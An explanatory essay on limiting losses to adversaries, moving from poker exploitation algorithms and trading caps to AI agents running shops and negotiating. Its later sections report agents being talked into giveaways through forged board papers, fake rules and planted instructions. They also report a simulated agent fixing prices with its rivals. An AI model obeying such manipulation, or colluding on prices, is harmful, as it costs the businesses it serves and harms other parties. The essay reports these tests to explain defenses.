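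Lucky wins don't count as gifts. When the even mix happens to beat an opponent's rock, the player scores a point, but the mix still averages zero against rock. A player who risked points won by luck could lose on average, because lucky wins would raise the amount the opponent can take and bad luck would never lower it.

The rule sometimes forgoes obvious profits. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always throws scissors never gives a gift, since scissors does as well as any other throw against the even mix. The player could win every round by throwing rock, but the rule forbids it because the first throw would risk a point that the opponent hasn't given away. The trader has the same problem, since refusing earns nothing and accepting the first offer risks $5,000. For a trader who had already made $5,000 from one counterparty, however, the rule would limit the loss to those profits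 if that counterparty finally cheated.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods require an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst-case payoff of the player's starting policy. If that policy guarantees an average of −0.1, the player can exploit mistakes without falling below −0.1. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also argues that the usual standard is too strict when the starting policy is itself exploitable. Both approaches avoid making the starting policy's weaknesses worse, but neither removes them.

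### Measuring exposure before playing

A player can also compute the worst case of each new policy before using it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, do this in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Their program starts with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It treats a difference from equilibrium as a weakness only when the evidence indicates that it exceeds 10 percentage points, and the chance of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%.

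The program then computes a restricted response to the weaknesses it has confirmed. Before playing this response, it calculates the exact maximum that any opponent could win against it. If that amount is above a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand, the program rejects the response and tries a more cautious one. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't push its average loss per hand above the limit.

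Li and Huang compared several methods over matches of 800 hands against 24 scripted opponents. They reported average gains relative to equilibrium play near the end of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Test a suspected weakness, then exploit it fully once it has proved profitable | 0.034 | not calculated |
| Play a best response to the model half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
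| Play only responses within the budget | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Playing a full best response half the time earned slightly more than the budgeted method, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the budget. The method of hedging therefore matters as well as the amount. Following a risky policy half the time keeps about half its exploitability, whereas a restricted response can avoid the most dangerous parts of that policy.

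The budget also limited losses against deceptive opponents. One of them played badly until the program departed from equilibrium, then switched to the best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands across three games and found no loss above the calculated limit.

However, the program misses many profits. It earned less than a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have allowed. Of 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, it exploited one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it earned nothing from three opponents whose mistakes were worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

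A budget per hand also doesn't limit the total loss. At 0.15 chips per hand, a worst-case opponent could win 120 chips on average over 800 hands, and 1,500 over 10,000. Ganzfried and Sandholm's gift rule limits the total expected loss, but a player who follows it may have to wait longer before exploiting anyone. The trader has the same choice between limiting the loss on each deal and limiting the total.

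### Outside two-player zero-sum games

All these guarantees depend on the safe policy actually being safe. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. When the players' interests partly overlap, or there are more than two players, an equilibrium policy may guarantee much less.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives an example with the game of chicken. Both drivers get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. But a driver who follows that policy against someone who never swerves averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. A driver who always swerves never gets less than −1.

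Always swerving is too cautious against most people, since an opponent who never swerves also risks a crash. Ganzfried's compromise is to assume that the opponent tries to do the most harm with probability ε and otherwise acts in their own interest. In this game, driving straight beats swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. The equilibrium policy remains suitable for any ε up to that break-even share, and above it the driver should always swerve.

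In other games, a third policy is better than both the equilibrium policy and maximin when ε is in a middle range. In Ganzfried's example of a guard who protects one of three targets, that range is from about 31% to about 57%. The equilibrium policy is suitable below it, and maximin above it. Ganzfried's method applies to games with more players, but finding such a policy is at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium, which nobody knows how to do quickly in general. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, instead have the player set two figures, one for confidence in a prediction about the opponent and one for how much risk to tolerate.

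The guarantees also hold only if the payoffs are limited. Li and colleagues show that in fair games where no payoff is larger than α, a player who follows a belief with weight λ can keep the gaps to (1 − λ)α when the belief is right and (1 + λ)α when it is wrong. If the payoffs have no upper limit, these gaps have no upper limit either. The mixed rule also fails, because any positive weight on an unlimited loss outweighs every finite gain.

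Minimax regret can even favour the adversary. Pascal's largest possible regret is the vast promised reward if he refuses the mugger, but only his wallet if he pays, so he would pay however unlikely the promise was. If a deal could bring either an unlimited gain or an unlimited loss, accepting and refusing both have unlimited regret, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

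## Accepting with a limit on the loss

The trader can often change the terms of an offer instead of simply accepting or refusing a $5,000 risk. Suppose the new terms limit what a hostile counterparty can take to $1,000. The break-even share rises from about 0.2% to about 1%, and the expected value rises from $4.99 to 0.999 × $10 − 0.001 × $1,000 = $8.99. Even if the new terms cost the trader $2 on every ordinary trade, the expected value is still $6.99.

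The table shows the average result per offer at different hostile shares.

| Hostile share | No cap | Free $1,000 cap | $1,000 cap costing $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $9.50 | $9.90 | $7.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.99 | $8.99 | $6.99 |
| 3 in 1,000 | −$5.03 | $6.97 | $4.98 |
| 1 in 100 | −$40.10 | −$0.10 | −$2.08 |

The $2 cap saves more than it costs if more than about one counterparty in 2,000 is hostile. Its main benefit is that the business stays profitable even when the trader's estimate is wrong by a factor of three, or even seven.

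A cap also means the trader needs less evidence and less wealth. If the cap is free, about 300 clean trades in a row would be enough for 95% confidence that accepting is profitable, instead of 1,500, and the minimum wealth at which a trader following Kelly's rule could accept falls from about $10,000 to about $1,100. Some cheats may also stay away, because one who has to spend $2,000 on false papers would lose money by taking $1,000.

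### What each kind of limit protects against

A small first order limits what the trader can lose to a stranger with no track record. This protects against cheats in a hurry, but a patient cheat can fill small orders honestly until a larger one is worth stealing, so the trader should raise the limit slowly. If honest dealing so far has cost a cheat only $300 in time and fees, the next order should not put $1,000 at risk, because the cheat would still profit by taking it.

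Payment after delivery protects a buyer from a seller who never sends the goods, but the seller then risks not being paid. Escrow protects both, because a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. But the third party has to be honest, and someone has to decide what happens if the goods arrive damaged.

The trader could instead require a $4,000 deposit and keep it if the counterparty cheats, which would reduce the trader's loss from $5,000 to $1,000. Honest people would get their deposits back, but some of them won't have $4,000 to spare and will take their business elsewhere. The trader should count those lost sales as part of the cost.

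Insurance moves the loss to someone else without preventing it. If one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile, an insurer who covers $4,000 of each $5,000 loss will pay out $4 per trade on average and must charge at least that much. A $4 premium brings the trader's expected value from $8.99 back down to $4.99. The policy may still save the trader from ruin, but it doesn't raise the average profit as a deposit or escrow can. A cap on the insurer's payout also doesn't cap the trader's loss. If the insurer pays at most $4,000 and a cheat finds a way to take $50,000, the trader loses $46,000.

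A budget can limit losses even from attacks that nobody foresaw, but only if spending stops when the money runs out. A trader who has promised to deliver goods next year at $100 has no such limit, because the loss grows as the market price rises. The trader could add one by paying now for the right to buy the goods at $120. The loss would then be at most $20 plus the price of that right, as long as whoever sold the right honors it.

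Requiring a second person's approval protects against persuasion and carelessness. If two people each approve one bad deal in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad deal in 100 gets past both. If the second person makes the same mistakes as the first, one in ten still gets through.

### Knowing the most one can lose

People often deal with businesses that try to take as much from them as possible. Some writers distinguish four ways to respond:

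- Leave.
- Pay whatever the business asks, and enjoy what it sells.
- Adopt a rule that limits what it can take, and pay up within that limit.
- Study its tricks and fight for a better deal.

Paying up makes sense only if the customer knows the maximum loss and thinks the deal is worth it. Someone who hates haggling can accept a car dealer's price because they can't lose more than that. But some people spend tens of thousands of dollars on extras in free mobile games, so players have to set their own maximum, and the best one is often zero.

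The trader needs to know the maximum too, because there is no way to work out the break-even share without it.

A rule can also limit what someone buys instead of how much they spend, as when a diner decides not to order wine or dessert. This avoids the tendency people have to spend their whole budget, especially when the seller finds out what it is. Bargaining for a better deal takes time and attention, and the customer may still not get one.

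These writers recommend leaving quite often, and always when the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. That is sensible with someone known to be greedy, but too strict with strangers. A trader who followed this advice would refuse the capped offer because the possible loss is 100 times the possible gain, even though the loss rarely happens. Even a greedy business may be safe for some customers. A credit card company that profits mainly from borrowers is still convenient for people who pay their bill in full each month.

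### How limits fail

An adversary who knows the limit can take the full amount. If a shop refunds any claim below $50 without checking it, dishonest customers will claim $49. Similarly, a trader who relies on the $1,000 cap and stops checking papers could attract more hostile offers. If the hostile share rose to 2%, the trader's return per offer would average 0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20, so the trader has to judge a cap by the hostile share it would produce.

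A cheat can also come back under a new name. With a limit of $1,000 per customer, a cheat who uses fifty identities can take $50,000. The limit therefore deters this cheat only if each new identity costs at least $1,000 to create. Otherwise the trader also needs a limit on total losses to new customers.

Stopping after the first loss helps only if the trader learns of it before opening more deals. A trader with 20 deals open at once could lose $20,000 to a gang that defaults on them all the same day. Limiting the total at risk to $3,000 would prevent this, but it would allow only three open deals. If each deal takes a week, the trader could complete 156 a year instead of 1,040. At an expected profit of $6.99 per deal, the limit would reduce expected profit by about $6,200 a year.

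The adversary may also argue for an exception, saying that the order is urgent, the customer is important, or the rule was never meant for a case like this. If the trader waives the limit whenever the reason sounds good, the limit stops only people who can't invent a good reason. A trader who never makes exceptions will turn away some honest customers with large orders. A compromise is to have someone who hasn't heard the customer's arguments check the facts and decide whether to make an exception. In the poker experiments, by contrast, the program could enforce its limit on exploitability because no opponent could argue with it.

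### AI agents that run shops

Several companies have tested AI agents by giving them money and letting people try to cheat them. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, including a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

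The warning didn't stop the agent from selling at a loss. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, and its biggest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also missed good deals. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

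The shop did better in a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a human still had to make the purchases. Losing weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes, but the evidence for any single limit is weak because the model improved at the same time and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

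Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, with power over financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the new agent. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

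They also nearly agreed to a contract with no upper limit on the loss. An engineer asked to lock in a price for buying a large quantity of onions in January. The chief executive proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose above that. At $1.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $400. A colleague stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, an objection that would have applied to almost no other vegetable.

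### The newspaper's vending machine

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters attack the same kind of agent. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a trial of about three weeks with nearly 70 journalists. The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and started with $1,000. It refused unsuitable requests at first, but after more than 140 messages from one reporter, it announced that everything would be free for two hours. Another reporter cited a fake company rule, and the agent cut all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away.

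By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, so its starting balance doesn't seem to have capped the loss. The loss was hundreds of dollars according to the headline, and the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A human had to approve every purchase in this version, but the approver was a journalist running the test and had little reason to protect the shop's profits.

The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the AI chief executive supervising it. The agent could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. A reporter then produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents suspected fraud at first. The chief executive demanded confirmation from a board member but accepted the papers after further discussion, and everything was free again.

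The $80 limit restricted what the agent could buy, but the agent could still give away everything it had already bought. The limit also applied per order, so 13 orders of $80 would cost more than the whole starting balance. A minimum price that neither agent could change would have prevented both giveaways, however convincing the forged papers were. Anthropic and Andon Labs think the agent may have lost track of its instructions as its record of conversations grew, which is another reason to enforce the limit outside the model.

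### AI agents that buy and negotiate

A budget worked better in a market where nobody was trying to cheat. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees each had an AI agent with $100 of company money to spend and a list of its owner's belongings to sell. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking their owners to approve any. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, but no agent could spend more than $100.

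The budget didn't protect people from small, repeated losses, which someone watching only for large losses would miss. In separate runs, Anthropic gave some participants the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, so those with the weaker model didn't notice that they were doing worse.

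*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against dishonest sellers in a simulated market built by Microsoft. Some businesses used false credentials, made-up reviews, scare stories about rivals or fake instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to a business that used fake instructions.

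A seller could also win without lying, by answering first. Depending on the model and the market, the agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. A spending limit doesn't prevent this. Making an agent wait for several proposals might help, but more options can also leave customers worse off. When the agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest leaving humans in control of high-stakes purchases.

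Microsoft researchers later looked for weaknesses that human testers would be unlikely to think of. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and a buyer with $30 valued them at $8 each. Any price in between would leave both better off. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds, it never made a deal outside that range. The researchers then gave the buyer strategies from a pool of about 30,000, many based on absurd stories that a person would dismiss at once.

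| Seller's model | Share of negotiations in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

Huang and colleagues warn that losing money in one transaction in 200 would be a serious risk for an agent in charge of a bank account. How serious the risk is depends on the limit on each loss. If the other 199 transactions earn $10 each, the agent makes money overall as long as the average loss stays below $1,990. But the rate of one in 200 is an average over many strategies, and a real attacker could keep using the ones that worked best.

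The sellers lost money only when they accepted less than $4 a bean, so a simple program that blocked any sale below $4 would have prevented every loss without having to recognise any tricks. A buyer could still push the price down to $4.01, and the rule works only if the seller knows what the goods are worth. That is easy with coffee beans, but the first agent in Anthropic's office quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost.

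A limit on each agent's losses may not limit the total loss to a company that uses many agents. Huang and colleagues report that in earlier Microsoft tests, a single malicious message spread through more than 100 connected agents. If 100 agents can each place an $80 order, a trick that works on all of them could cost the company $8,000 before anyone reviews the first order.

These trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be harder to fool, but they may also face stronger opponents. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, and that hidden instructions can be highly effective when AI agents negotiate with each other. Futurism describes a simulation in which an agent running on Claude fixed prices with its rivals, steered them towards expensive suppliers and sold snacks to desperate rivals at a large markup.

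Companies are also giving agents more kinds of decisions. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs now has AI agents running whole shops and cafés. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. An $80 limit on orders wouldn't apply to a job offer, which can commit the business to paying wages for months.
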